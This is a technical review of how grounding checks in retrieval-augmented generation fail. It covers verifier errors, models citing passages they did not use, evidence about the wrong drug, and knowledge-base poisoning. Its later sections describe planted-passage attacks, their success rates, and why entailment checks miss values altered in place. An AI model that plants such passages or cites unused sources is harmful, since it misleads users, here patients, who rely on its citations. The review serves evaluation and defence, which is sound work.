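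Verifiers do well when the evidence is clear and the error is an addition or contradiction. In GauntletScore, two models checked every claim, and if both were highly confident that the source supported it, the system accepted it without consulting a third. This happened for 5,911 claims, about a fifth of the total, and the verdict was right for 98.7% of them. Bouke's detector also found invented details and contradictions about equally well. A check can therefore save a reviewer a lot of reading, though it can still miss a plain error. In an example from *Just Ask Jev* (2026), a judge missed that an answer had added "which killed 224 people", a figure absent from the source.

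### How the set-up changes verdicts

The same verifier can give very different results depending on how much of the source it is given. Cochran discovered this through a mistake in his own study. He compared an ordinary RAG system with one that first rewrote the papers as a wiki, using 13 questions about 24 research papers. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the cited text supported each claim. But the scoring script kept only the first 1,500 characters of each cited passage, and the RAG system's passages were about 2,500 characters long. This truncated the evidence for 128 of the RAG system's 132 cited claims and none of the wiki's, because the wiki's excerpts were much shorter.

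When Cochran ran the test again with full passages, 57 of the 132 verdicts changed. The share of RAG claims judged supported rose from 18.9% to 53.8%, and the share judged unsupported fell from 34.1% to 12.1%. The wiki's supported share rose only from 40.2% to 41.5%, so the wiki was now behind RAG after appearing to be far ahead.

Some of this came from chance rather than the missing text. A language model used as a judge can give different verdicts on the same claim and evidence. When Cochran repeated the original test with the passages still cut, 19 verdicts changed. But the overall rates stayed close to the originals, with 22.7% supported, so chance doesn't explain the large shift.

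GPT-5.4 was too strict a judge even when given full passages. Two people checked 100 of the cited claims and agreed on 94. The model's verdicts matched one person's on 69 claims and the other's on 65, up from 54 and 50 with shortened passages. In every remaining disagreement, the person had accepted a claim that the model rated as only partly supported or, in a few cases, contradicted.

Rating a whole answer's groundedness with a single score was even less reliable. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated 26 answers from 1 to 10, and the rank correlation between their ratings was 0.04, which is almost no agreement. The correlation was 0.81 when they rated a more concrete criterion, how well an answer connected findings from different papers. The sample is small, but the result supports judging claims one by one.

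The wording of the question also matters, as the earlier experiments on overstatement showed. *Just Ask Jev* tested a decision model on RAGTruth and reported an AUC of 0.788 with a general question about hallucination and 0.880 with a question about faithfulness to the source. On LLM-AggreFact the difference was no more than 0.03, so an operator cannot assume that wording that helps with one kind of document will help with another.

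### How often real citations support their claims

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues had people check the answers of four commercial AI search engines and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. Xu and colleagues found a much lower rate of problems in a more recent audit, judging about 11% of 98,020 atomic claims to be insufficiently supported. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, reports the audit's results.

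Products have probably improved, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Liu and colleagues judged whole sentences, which fail if any part lacks support, while Xu and colleagues judged single facts. The survey also notes that problems with retrieving sources and judging claims limit the newer result.

The measured rate of support can depend as much on the judge as on the product. In Cochran's study, human judges found that citations fully supported 78% of a sample of RAG claims and considered 16% unsupported, while GPT-5.4 found full support for 53.8% of all the RAG claims. This difference shows how far an automatic audit can be from a human one, but the claims came from one research system answering 13 questions, so the results do not show how commercial products perform.

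Broken links are easier to fix than unsupported claims. Rao and colleagues gave three commercial models a tool that tested whether each cited link worked, and let them correct their answers. The share of links confirmed broken fell from 4.9–16.0% to less than 1%. The tool doesn't compare the page with the claim, so it can supplement a grounding check but not replace one.

### What error rates mean in practice

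How useful a flag is depends on what share of the claims are unsupported. Suppose a hospital's assistant produces 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported. The check catches 80% of the unsupported claims and also flags 10% of the supported ones (its false-alarm rate).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Supported claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **All claims** | **135** | **865** | **1,000** |

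Only 40 of the 135 flags, or about 30%, are correct. Most are false alarms because supported claims far outnumber unsupported ones. The check is still useful, since only about 1.2% of the claims that pass are unsupported, compared with 5% of all claims. A reviewer who reads only the flagged claims finds four-fifths of the unsupported ones while reading 13.5% of all claims.

The assumed rates are slightly better than those of some current verifiers. Two of the models in GauntletScore, used alone, caught about 67% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejected about 11% of supported ones. At these rates, the hospital would get 138 flags, about a quarter of them correct, and 16 or 17 unsupported claims would pass.

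When more claims are unsupported, a larger share of the flags will be correct. With the original check and an unsupported rate of 11%, as in Xu and colleagues' audit, 88 of the 177 flags would be correct, but 22 unsupported claims would pass instead of 10. An operator therefore needs to know the unsupported rate in its own system, which it can't find just by counting flags. In the first example, the check flags 13.5% of claims when only 5% are unsupported.

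False alarms also add up over a long answer. If each supported claim has a probability f of a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, the chance that a faultless answer with n claims gets at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

For f = 0.1 and n = 11, about the length of the RAG answers in Cochran's study, this is 69%. Blocking every answer with a flagged claim would then block most of the faultless ones. Alarms within an answer are unlikely to be fully independent, so the figure is only a rough guide.

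Deleting only the flagged claims avoids this, but in the hospital example it would remove 95 supported claims along with the 40 unsupported ones. If one of those 95 is the warning that people with kidney disease must not take M, deleting it would make a good answer dangerous.

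## Supporting citations that were not used or concern another subject

A supporting passage can mislead the reader even when the documents are accurate and the verifier makes no mistakes. The model may have answered from memory and then cited a passage that happened to support the answer. The passage may also be about a different medicine, year or person from the one in the question, which a check can miss if its input leaves out the question.

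### Correct and faithful citations

Wallat and colleagues call a correct citation faithful only if the cited document also had a causal effect on the claim. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the retriever finds a document stating that it is Berlin. The model might take the answer from the document, or it might recall the answer from training and then look for a document that agrees, which the researchers call post-rationalization. The sentence and citation are the same either way, so a reader can't tell from them which happened.

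This matters most when documents change. Suppose a generator learned in training that adults take 10 mg of medicine M a day, and it cites P1, which gives the same dose. The hospital then replaces P1 with a new leaflet that lowers the dose to 5 mg. A generator that relied on P1 would change its answer, but one that relied on memory might keep writing 10 mg and cite the new leaflet. The operator could not have predicted this from the old citations, so only the verifier is left to catch the outdated dose before it reaches a patient.

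Some systems write the answer first and then search for documents that support it, as Google's double-check button did. Wallat and colleagues consider citations found this way unfaithful by design. Citations that a model writes along with its answer may be faithful, but they aren't guaranteed to be.

To look for post-rationalization, the researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite documents. They copied a few words from an answer, such as the name of the actor Carl Weathers, to the end of a document that did not support the answer, then asked the question again. In one case, the model cited Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address as a source on who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*.

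The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document came from an unrelated question, and in 57% when the model had rated it relevant but had not cited it. These figures exclude the roughly one-third of cases in which the copied words did not reappear in the new answer.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. They took four words from the model's answer and added them to a retrieved passage that it had not cited. The model switched its citation to the altered passage for 9 to 15% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, but for only 2.9% on the web passages in RAGTruth.

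Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully. The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of about seven percentage points.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible explanation for their results. The altered passage does contain the copied words, so a model told to answer only from the passages may cite it to follow that instruction. The test shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but it doesn't establish where the answer came from.

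### Replacing a value and asking again

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether answers came from the passages or from the model's memory. They chose a value, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. They classed the answer as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original. They left out questions that contained the value and discarded most answers that gave both values or neither.

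In one example, the passages were changed to date the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1977 and cited three of them. When the passages were changed to date the first iPhone to 1967, the same model answered 1967, which is wrong but did come from the passages it cited.

They ran the test on six models, with 800 questions each:

| Model | Answers from memory | Memory answers with a citation | Objections to the passages |
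|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 25.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 0.9% |

The four larger models cited passages for nearly all their memory answers, about as often as they did for answers from the passages. Larger Qwen models tended to answer from memory more often, but Llama did so more often than a Qwen model nearly twice its size. All six models date from 2024 and have at most about 15 billion parameters, so the trend might not continue in the much larger models behind current commercial products.

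The rates also depend on how far the researchers moved the dates. The table shows results for changes of 18 to 40 years. With changes of two to five years, the rate fell to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B, and with changes of 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. The test therefore partly measures whether a model rejects implausible dates, which may be good judgement. The results for small changes better indicate how often a model ignores a believable passage.

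An early version of the test gave much higher rates because it left the passages' titles unchanged. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" revealed the true year even when the text below it gave 2029. Changing the titles as well lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

In 140 cases, about a quarter of the records for Qwen2.5-14B, the model's answer included both the false value and the original one, with a note that the source seemed wrong. For example, when the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, the model repeated the date but added that it might be wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted such answers as coming from the passages because they included the false value. Without them, 20.0% of the model's answers would count as coming from memory.

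Three people who did not know the automatic labels also judged 120 of this model's answers. Their majority verdict matched the label in 82.8% of cases. Most disagreements involved answers that repeated the false value while objecting to it. The people tended to attribute these answers to memory.

### Why an entailment check cannot detect memory answers

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether an entailment model could distinguish answers drawn from memory from those based on the passages. Its AUC ranged from 0.452 to 0.553 across the six generators, which is close to chance. Three other entailment models did little better.

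The researchers call this blindness structural. A model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the passage supports the claim whether or not the model used it. A better verifier would confirm that agreement more reliably, but it still couldn't determine whether the model used the passage.

This argument is sound for ordinary documents, but it doesn't explain the experiment's results. The verifiers checked answers against the altered passages, which no longer agreed with the memory answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 memory answers cited a passage containing the value it gave. A competent verifier should therefore have rejected all 35, as it should reject 1977 when the passage gives 1952. Instead, the memory answers had an average entailment score of 0.329, higher than the 0.214 for the other answers.

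The near-chance scores reflect both weak verifiers and a limit of the method. With M's new leaflet, a stronger verifier should detect that 10 mg contradicts 5 mg. Before the leaflet changed, even a perfect verifier would have accepted the 10 mg answer, whether it came from P1 or from memory.

Examining the generator works better than comparing texts, but not well enough to rely on. Abbas and colleagues measured how much the generator's probabilities at the disputed value changed when they removed the passages. The method had an average AUC of 0.79, but fewer than half of the answers it flagged came from memory, even at the best setting.

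This method shows what a model can answer from memory, but not whether it used that memory. Qwen2.5-7B could give 220 of the values without any passages, but when given an altered passage, it followed the passage for 191 of them. Replacing a value in the passage and asking again is a more direct test. It requires an extra answer each time, so an operator might run it on a sample to estimate how often the system answers without using its documents.

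Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model should leave out the citation when it answers from memory, or list "model memory" as the source. This would be more honest, but the model would need to correctly identify where its answer came from.

### How a model decides to cite

The same words can lead to a citation for different reasons, so van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it each question twice, once with a short supporting document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant one. They told it to cite the document only if it was relevant.

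They then used activation patching, which copies the numbers that one part of a model computes in one run into the same place in another run. After each copy, they measured whether the model had become more likely to start a citation or to end the sentence without one. If copying a part's numbers changes these probabilities, that part influences whether the model cites.

Many parts of the model contributed to the citation. An important early step matched a name in the document, "Uganda" in this example, with the same name in the question. Copying the numbers at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or disrupt the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. The numbers at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss had expected these numbers to matter more if the model cited a document because it had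 found the answer there.

They conclude that a shallow process, running alongside the one that produces the answer, can determine whether a model cites a source. Strengthening the parts they identified restored more than 90% of missing citations and had little effect on whether the answers were correct.

Their main experiments used one small model with one short document at a time. They also did not trace how the model produced its answers, so the separation between answering and citing is an inference. But a tendency to match names would help explain why a few copied words could lead to citations in the tests by Wallat and colleagues and by Khan and Bhuyan.

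### Evidence about another medicine

A model can also use a true passage and still mislead the reader, if the passage is about something else. Suppose the hospital's knowledge base includes a leaflet for medicine N, and the retriever finds this passage when the patient asks about M:

- P4: The adult dose of N is 25 mg a day.

The generator writes, "The adult dose is 25 mg a day [P4]." It did use P4, and P4 is accurate, but P4 gives the dose of N and the question was about M, so the patient will take N's dose of M. The answer fails the "according to" test if the reader keeps the question in mind. A verifier given only the sentence and P4 has no basis for rejecting it.

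*Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) studies this error in medical RAG systems. It defines deceptive grounding as presenting clinical evidence about one drug as evidence about another. An answer with this error can pass automated checks for invented facts, unfaithfulness to the documents and fake citations.

The researchers tested 13 models, and error rates ranged from 8% to 87% under the conditions most likely to provoke the error. Rates reached 86.7% in models with extra medical training, so specialist knowledge did not prevent the error. When the researchers removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the documents, the error disappeared, but the models invented evidence instead. A grounding check would catch this failure more easily, because no passage would support the invented claims.

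Caruzzo and colleagues also measured how often this error occurs in a deployed RAG system, which is a better guide to ordinary use than tests designed to provoke it. The rate was 7.8% across 740 drug-disease pairs. It was higher for recently approved drugs, at 13.6%, perhaps because the system had fewer documents about them.

Their remedy is an entity check, which tests whether the cited evidence applies to the drug in the question. Measured against human judgements, the check caught 98.7% of the errors, and 97.0% of its flags were correct. At those rates, it would flag about 59 of the 740 pairs, two of them wrongly, and miss one error. According to Caruzzo and colleagues, no evaluation framework included such a check in July 2026.

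### True answers to neighbouring questions

The same error can happen with a date or another detail of the question. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked search agents how many new academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024. The correct answer was 123, but the researchers had added pages with the 2023 figure, 108, to the search results. One agent answered 108, while another noticed the difference in year and answered 123.

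To produce such pages, they had GPT-5.4 change each benchmark question slightly so that it had a different answer. They then created ten pages answering each changed question and ranked them with the real search results by similarity to the agent's query. They tested three agents on four benchmarks, with 100 questions per benchmark and three runs per question.

The added pages lowered accuracy by 5.9 percentage points on average across the 12 combinations of agent and benchmark. The largest drop was 17.3 points, from 69.3% to 52.0%, for Tongyi DeepResearch on the XBench benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash lost only 3.3 points on the same questions. In a sample of 100 runs for each agent, Tongyi DeepResearch opened an added page in 74 runs and Gemini in two.

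An answer to a neighbouring question can sometimes help. Gemini's accuracy on another benchmark, BrowseComp+, rose from 43.0% to 52.3% when such answers were added, and in at least one case it used the added answer as a clue. But when Tongyi DeepResearch was searching for a chemical's database number, it found the chemical's molecular weight instead. It identified the difference, but then searched for a compound with that weight and gave the wrong compound's number.

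These figures don't show how often the problem arises in ordinary searches, because the researchers planted the pages. Some of the evidence may also have been false. People who checked 40 of the changed questions could confirm the new answer for only 34, although none of the new answers was correct for the original question.

Zhang and colleagues also instructed the agent, GPT-5 mini, to keep every constraint in the question fixed and to state exactly what each piece of evidence supported before using it. On XBench, the share of runs in which it gave the neighbouring answer fell from 20.7% to 14.3%. However, its accuracy with the added pages rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, compared with about 64% without those pages. When the agent avoided a planted answer, it often seems to have given another wrong answer instead.

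### Checking the claim together with the question

A stricter grounding check could use the question to work out what each claim is about. The benefit depends on how the generator words its answer. Here are three ways it might use P4 to answer the question about M, assuming a verifier that makes no mistakes:

| Answer citing P4 | Compared with P4 alone | Read with the question about M |
|---|---|---|
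| The adult dose of M is 25 mg a day. | Fails | Fails |
| The adult dose is 25 mg a day. | Passes | Fails |
| The adult dose of N is 25 mg a day. | Passes | Supported, but does not answer the question |

The software can catch the answer that names no medicine by adding the missing name before it runs the check. The claim becomes "The adult dose of M is 25 mg a day", which P4 does not support. Rashkin and colleagues' AIS standard already requires a paraphrase that stands on its own. The same step would turn the answer "108" into a claim about new staff in 2024, which a page about 2023 does not support.

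Checking groundedness and relevance separately may not be enough. AWS scores both, and its relevance test should flag the answer that names N. But "The adult dose is 25 mg a day" could score well on both, since P4 contains that dose and the patient asked about a dose. The verifier can detect the error only by considering the question, the claim and the passage together.

The passage also has to identify its subject. If the software cuts N's leaflet below the heading, P4 might contain only "The adult dose is 25 mg a day". Even a verifier that is given the question could then assume the passage is about M. Keeping the leaflet's title with every passage would prevent this.

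A stricter check may also reject good evidence. *Search Broadly, Seek Evidence on Both Sides, Decide Narrowly* (2026) describes a system that verifies events in medical records and excludes other patients' evidence from its verdicts. The rule worked even when the researchers added distracting evidence, but the system recognised only 76.3% of the supported claims. The rule may not account for all of the missed claims, but the result shows that a check must accept the right evidence as well as exclude the wrong evidence.

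An entity check for medicines could make similar mistakes. It might reject a passage that calls M by its brand name, or a kidney warning that covers M's whole class of medicines. To avoid this, it would need a reliable list of names and classes, and a rule for when evidence about a class applies to M. Dates and places need their own rules, since a 2023 staff count does not answer a question about 2024, but a dose from a 2023 leaflet may still be current.

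Adding the question to the check would not reveal that a model answered from memory, because a passage the model did not use can still agree with the answer and be about the right medicine. It would also miss the altered-source answer, because P1 is about M and answers the patient's question, even though the 40 mg dose it gives is false.

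## Why an answer drawn from a compromised source passes the check

A compromised source is a document in the knowledge base whose content is false or distorted because of an attack or a mistake. If the retriever finds a false passage and the generator repeats it, the passage supports the claim, so a grounding check should accept it. The altered-source answer about medicine M passes because both P1 and the answer give 40 mg instead of the true 10 mg.

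### Kinds of compromised source

Compromised sources differ in how the false statement got into the knowledge base and in whether the correct one is still there.

| Kind | Example | Does the knowledge base still contain the correct dose? |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | Someone adds a page that gives M's dose as 40 mg | Yes, in P1 |
| Altered in place | Someone changes the dose in P1 from 10 mg to 40 mg | Only if another document repeats it |
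| Outdated | The manufacturer lowers the dose to 5 mg, but P1 still gives 10 mg | Only if someone has added the new leaflet |
| Honestly wrong | The leaflet's author typed 100 mg by mistake | Only if another document gives it |

How an attacker can plant false text depends on where the documents come from. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) mentions editing Wikipedia pages, publishing false web pages and, for a company archive, getting help from an insider. It cites an earlier study's conservative estimate that attackers could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

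A source can be wrong even if no attacker has tampered with it, because it may be outdated or contain an honest mistake. Lewis and colleagues' model named the wrong world leaders when it retrieved from a version of Wikipedia from the wrong year.

A planted document can contain instructions to the model instead of false evidence. This is usually called prompt injection, and *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) treats it as a related but separate threat. In a drug leaflet, such instructions are easier to spot than a false dose, which looks just like a true one.

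### Why the verifier accepts the false claim

Let P be the passages that the verifier receives and s a claim in the answer. The argument has three premises:

1. The verdict depends only on P and s.
2. P contains a passage with a false statement.
3. The generator repeats that statement as s.

The false passage then supports s, so a perfect verifier gives φ(P, s) = 1. The calculation doesn't depend on whether s is true. With the original leaflet, the passage and the answer both give 10 mg, and with the altered leaflet they both give 40 mg. Because the texts agree in both cases, a verifier would need information from elsewhere to accept one answer and reject the other.

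Real verifiers sometimes reject supported claims, but these errors don't help to find false sources. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 11% of supported claims, about the rate of two of the models in GauntletScore. It would flag about 11 of every 100 answers that repeat the altered dose and about as many of every 100 that repeat the correct dose from an unaltered leaflet, so a flag would not be evidence of tampering.

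The chance that a false statement gets through is the product of three probabilities:

Pr(gets through) = Pr(retrieved) × Pr(repeated, if retrieved) × Pr(accepted, if repeated).

Suppose the retriever finds the false passage 90% of the time, the generator then repeats it 70% of the time, and the verifier accepts 89% of supported claims. The false statement gets through in 56% of cases. A perfect verifier would raise that to 63%, because it would never reject a supported claim. Protection has to come from the retriever missing the passage, the generator not repeating it, or the verifier using more than the passages that support the claim.

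### How often planted passages change the answer

Zou and colleagues showed that an attacker needs only a few false passages to change a system's answer. Their attacker could not read the knowledge base or query the generator, but could add five texts for each targeted question. In one knowledge base of 2,681,468 genuine texts, five more made up about 0.0002% of the total. On questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the system gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. The study's headline figure for this attack success rate is 90%.

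Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for a successful attack. The retriever must rank the false passage among the top results for the question, and the generator must produce the attacker's answer when given that passage. The second and third premises hold under these conditions.

Their generators were models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, but newer models are also vulnerable, even to a single planted document. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presented attacks limited to one text per question. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five such attacks on eight models, including its own attack, which used planted documents of at most 100 words. The comparison used three sets of 100 questions, all of which the system had answered correctly before the attacks. The ranges below cover all five attacks and all three question sets for five of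 the models.

| Generator | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 41–94% |
| GPT-4o | 25–67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40–99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29–91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 34–60% |

No attack worked best on every model. Newer models weren't always safer. GPT-5.2 had a higher rate than the older GPT-4o in all 15 comparisons.

These rates probably overstate the danger. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted every response that contained the attacker's answer, even if the response rejected it. Dahal and Xiong tested the effect of this by giving Llama-3-8B one planted passage for each of 100 questions from HotpotQA, a set that often requires facts from several articles. The false answer appeared in 60 responses, but a language model used as a judge classified only 35 of them as endorsing it and nine as unclear. On Natural Questions, the false answer appeared in 64 responses, and the judge classified 42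 as endorsing it.

The judge gave a definite verdict on 69 of 95 sampled responses, and people agreed with 64 of those verdicts. The planted passages may not explain all 60 HotpotQA responses, since 17 responses contained the false answer even when the researchers had planted nothing.

Planting more passages raised the number of false answers. With five per question, the false answer appeared in 92 of the 100 responses on Natural Questions. Dahal and Xiong then showed the generator each planted passage without the other four, and in 91 of the 92 cases, at least one passage was enough to produce the false answer.

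### When the retriever misses the false passage

A planted passage has to compete with genuine ones for a place in the prompt. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this by expanding the knowledge base with more texts that contained the correct answer. On Natural Questions, the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack fell from 62% to 11% with a medium number of extra texts and to 3% with a large number. They measured success using a language model's judgements rather than a search for matching words.

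Most of the fall seems to come from retrieval. The researchers also scored how well the retriever found the planted texts, and this score dropped from 0.96 to 0.48 and then to 0.19 as the correct texts took their places in the prompt.

Adding correct texts was less effective against the strongest attack in the benchmark. Its success rate on Natural Questions fell from 88% to 50% and then to 20% as more were added. On MS MARCO, a set of questions from Bing searches, it was still 44% with the largest number of correct texts. Zhang and colleagues also found much lower success rates in systems that adapt their retrieval to the question, partly because these systems sometimes retrieve nothing.

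Attacks can look more effective in small test collections than they would be in a large knowledge base. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one document per question. The attacks succeeded 86–91% of the time on Natural Questions, where the collection had at most 127 genuine passages, and 61–63% of the time on MS MARCO, where it had 9,139. The two sets of questions differ in other ways, so collection size may not explain the whole gap.

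A widely reported fact is therefore better protected than one that appears in a single document. Thousands of web pages name the chief executive of a large company, but a hospital's knowledge base may contain only one leaflet for M. If someone alters that leaflet in place, no correct passage is left to compete with it. The altered passage should also rank about where the original did in the search results, because embedding models handle numbers poorly.

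### Whether the generator repeats what it reads

A generator may not repeat a statement that conflicts with what it learned in training. Some models did not when Abbas and colleagues tested them with altered dates. But the model must detect the conflict and act on it, and an experiment with dangerous medical evidence suggests that many models rarely do.

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, built a dataset called MedCounterFact from 203 medical questions. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another, and comes with reports of randomised trials. The researchers replaced the name of the treatment, in both the question and the reports, with one of four things:

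- a made-up word, such as "blirbex"
- a real treatment, usually for some other condition
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball
- a toxic or illegal substance, such as mustard gas or heroin

This produced 809 test items. Models could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain". The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-405B.

None of the models refused to answer on safety grounds. When they had the trial reports, they mostly gave the same answers as for the real treatments. Telling a model that it was an experienced clinician made no difference. A prompt that encouraged scepticism helped slightly, but for every model the share of "uncertain" answers rose by less than 13 percentage points on average compared with the real treatments.

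The models seem to have had relevant knowledge that they did not use. Without the trial reports, they chose "uncertain" more often, and their reasoning was more likely to indicate that something was odd. With the reports, up to 80% of outputs about toxic substances gave no such indication. When a model's reasoning did identify a problem, it sometimes explained it away, as in one case where it suggested that a SIM card might be "a type of flat, possibly absorbable" material.

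Mo and colleagues followed one such change inside Qwen2.5-7B. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal numbers whether a word stood for a treatment or an ordinary object. As the model processed trial reports about a "toaster", the classifier first placed the word among the objects, then among the treatments after about six mentions. This shift didn't occur when the word appeared in randomly chosen trial sentences. The test covered only one word and one small model, but the result fits the pattern in the answers.

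Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and neither did a model with extra medical training. All nine are weaker than the best models of late 2026, which might object more often.

The result is also harder to interpret because the task was to say what the given studies show, and a model that does this accurately has arguably done its job. The researchers accept that following the supplied evidence is usually desirable and don't claim to know where the limit should be. They are concerned that the models gave confident answers without any warning. A grounding check would not add a warning, since the trial reports support the answers.

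A false dose of M is also much harder to spot than a trial of bowling balls. Many medicines have an adult dose of 40 mg, so a generator with no training data on M has no basis for rejecting the figure.

### What a verifier might notice

A verifier can reject a false claim that its source supports if the verifier uses knowledge from outside the passages. A general language model can do this even when instructed to judge only from the passages. If it learned in training that the dose of M is 10 mg, it may reject a claim that the dose is 40 mg.

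A verifier that overrules the documents based on its own knowledge makes errors when the documents are right and its knowledge is out of date. If the manufacturer lowers the dose to 5 mg and the hospital updates its leaflet, this verifier may reject the correct new dose, which defeats much of the purpose of RAG. The verifier also has no knowledge of a company's internal rules or a new telephone number, so it can't check them this way.

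A verifier might instead notice that the passages disagree. Suppose an attacker has left P1 alone and planted another passage:

- P5: The adult dose of M is 40 mg a day.

If the generator writes "Adults take 40 mg of M a day [P5]", the claim passes when the software gives the verifier only the cited passage. It also passes when the software tests each passage separately and accepts any claim that at least one of them supports. A verifier might detect the conflict between P1 and P5 only if it reads them together.

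A grounding check may accept the claim that the dose is 40 mg even when it is given both P5, which says 40 mg, and P1, which says 10 mg. In formal logic, adding a premise never cancels an entailment, so if P5 entails the claim, P1 and P5 together entail it too. A human reader would probably not agree that the dose is 40 mg "according to these passages". An entailment model learns from examples that people have labelled, so how it classifies a claim when the passages contradict each other depends on its training.

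Even a verifier that reacts to the conflict has no basis for choosing between 10 mg and 40 mg, because each dose has one passage for it and one against it. The conflict is still worth reporting to a person. If the attacker altered P1 in place, however, there may be no conflict.

A false claim can also rest partly on true documents. Dahal and Xiong planted passages designed to produce a false answer only when combined with genuine ones. With Llama-3-8B, the false answer appeared for 27 of 311 questions, but only seven of these cases required both kinds of passage. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, no case required both. Such attacks therefore seem difficult. But joining the passages before testing the claim, as ALCE does, would not stop them, because the passages together support the false claim.

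### An attempt to detect poisoning with an entailment model

Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, tested how much an entailment model contributes to finding poisoned documents. Their group at Tampere University in Finland built an "evaluation agent", a program that examines both the retrieved documents and the answer. It calculates a trust score

T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P),

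where F measures how strongly the documents entail the answer, C measures how well the documents agree with one another, and P is an estimated probability of poisoning. The estimate of P draws on signs such as suspicious phrases, odd formatting and contradictions within or between documents. If P is above 0.7, the program reduces T further, by up to 40%. It flags any answer with a score below 0.5.

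In each test on TruthfulQA, the researchers asked 50 questions with clean documents and the same 50 after altering 30% of the documents. This gave about 15 poisoned cases and 85 clean ones. They also tested a collection of 40 rules for writing secure software, 12 of which they altered. Llama 3.3 70B generated the answers.

| Change to the documents | Detected, TruthfulQA | Detected, software rules |
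|---|---|---|
| An added instruction | 100% | 100% |
| An added contradiction | 53.3% | 0% |
| Misleading qualifications | 20% | 0% |
| A name or number replaced in place | 0% | 58.3% |

The program reliably found added instructions, but on TruthfulQA it missed all 15 replacements of a name or number, the kind of change that turns 10 mg into 40 mg. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 0% to 20.4%. The rate averaged 3.3% over two runs, so the program appears to have caught one replacement when the test was repeated.

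It was better at finding replacements in the software rules because changing a technical term or value there could make one rule inconsistent with others. But the percentages imply that it caught seven of the 12 replacements and raised 17 false alarms. Its overall accuracy was 72.5%, while a program that accepted everything would have scored 85%.

In a test with mixed attacks, the program found none of the 15 poisoned cases when it used F alone, which is close to an ordinary grounding check. Its 84% accuracy implies that it flagged only one case, which was clean.

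This 0% is partly the result of a design choice. Giri and colleagues scored only entailment, not contradiction, because their entailment model, the older BART-large-MNLI, gave a contradiction score of about 0.99 both to real contradictions and to texts on unrelated subjects. Counting contradictions would have penalised answers whenever the retriever returned a harmless document on another topic. A better entailment model might allow a different design that detects some conflicts between an answer and its documents.

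The researchers' labelling of cases also lowers the detection rates. They counted a case as poisoned if they had altered the document written for that question, even if the retriever did not find it. They did not measure whether the generator repeated the falsehood, so some of the missed cases may have had correct answers. The result is consistent with the argument about entailment, but it does not measure how many false answers a grounding check lets through.

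The researchers conclude that the method itself, rather than its settings, limits the detection of text replaced in place. Changing the threshold or retrieving more documents did not help, because the altered text contained no sign of the change. They expect that detecting such changes will require knowledge from outside the documents.

### When the check flags the correct answer

A compromised source can also make a grounding check reject a correct answer. Suppose the altered P1 gives the dose as 40 mg, but the generator writes the true dose, 10 mg, which it learned in training. P1 does not support 10 mg, so even a verifier that makes no mistakes flags the answer.

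| Dose in P1 | Dose in the answer | Is the answer correct? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 10 mg | Yes | Passes |
| 10 mg | 40 mg | No | Flagged |
| 40 mg | 10 mg | Yes | Flagged |
| 40 mg | 40 mg | No | Passes |

While P1 is correct, the verdict matches the truth for both answers. After the alteration it is wrong for both.

*Trust or Abstain* (2026) distinguishes two abilities a generator needs. Context faithfulness is its accuracy on questions where only the retrieved text has the right answer, and knowledge faithfulness is its accuracy on questions where only the generator's memory does. A grounding check rewards following the text in both cases, so it penalises knowledge faithfulness.

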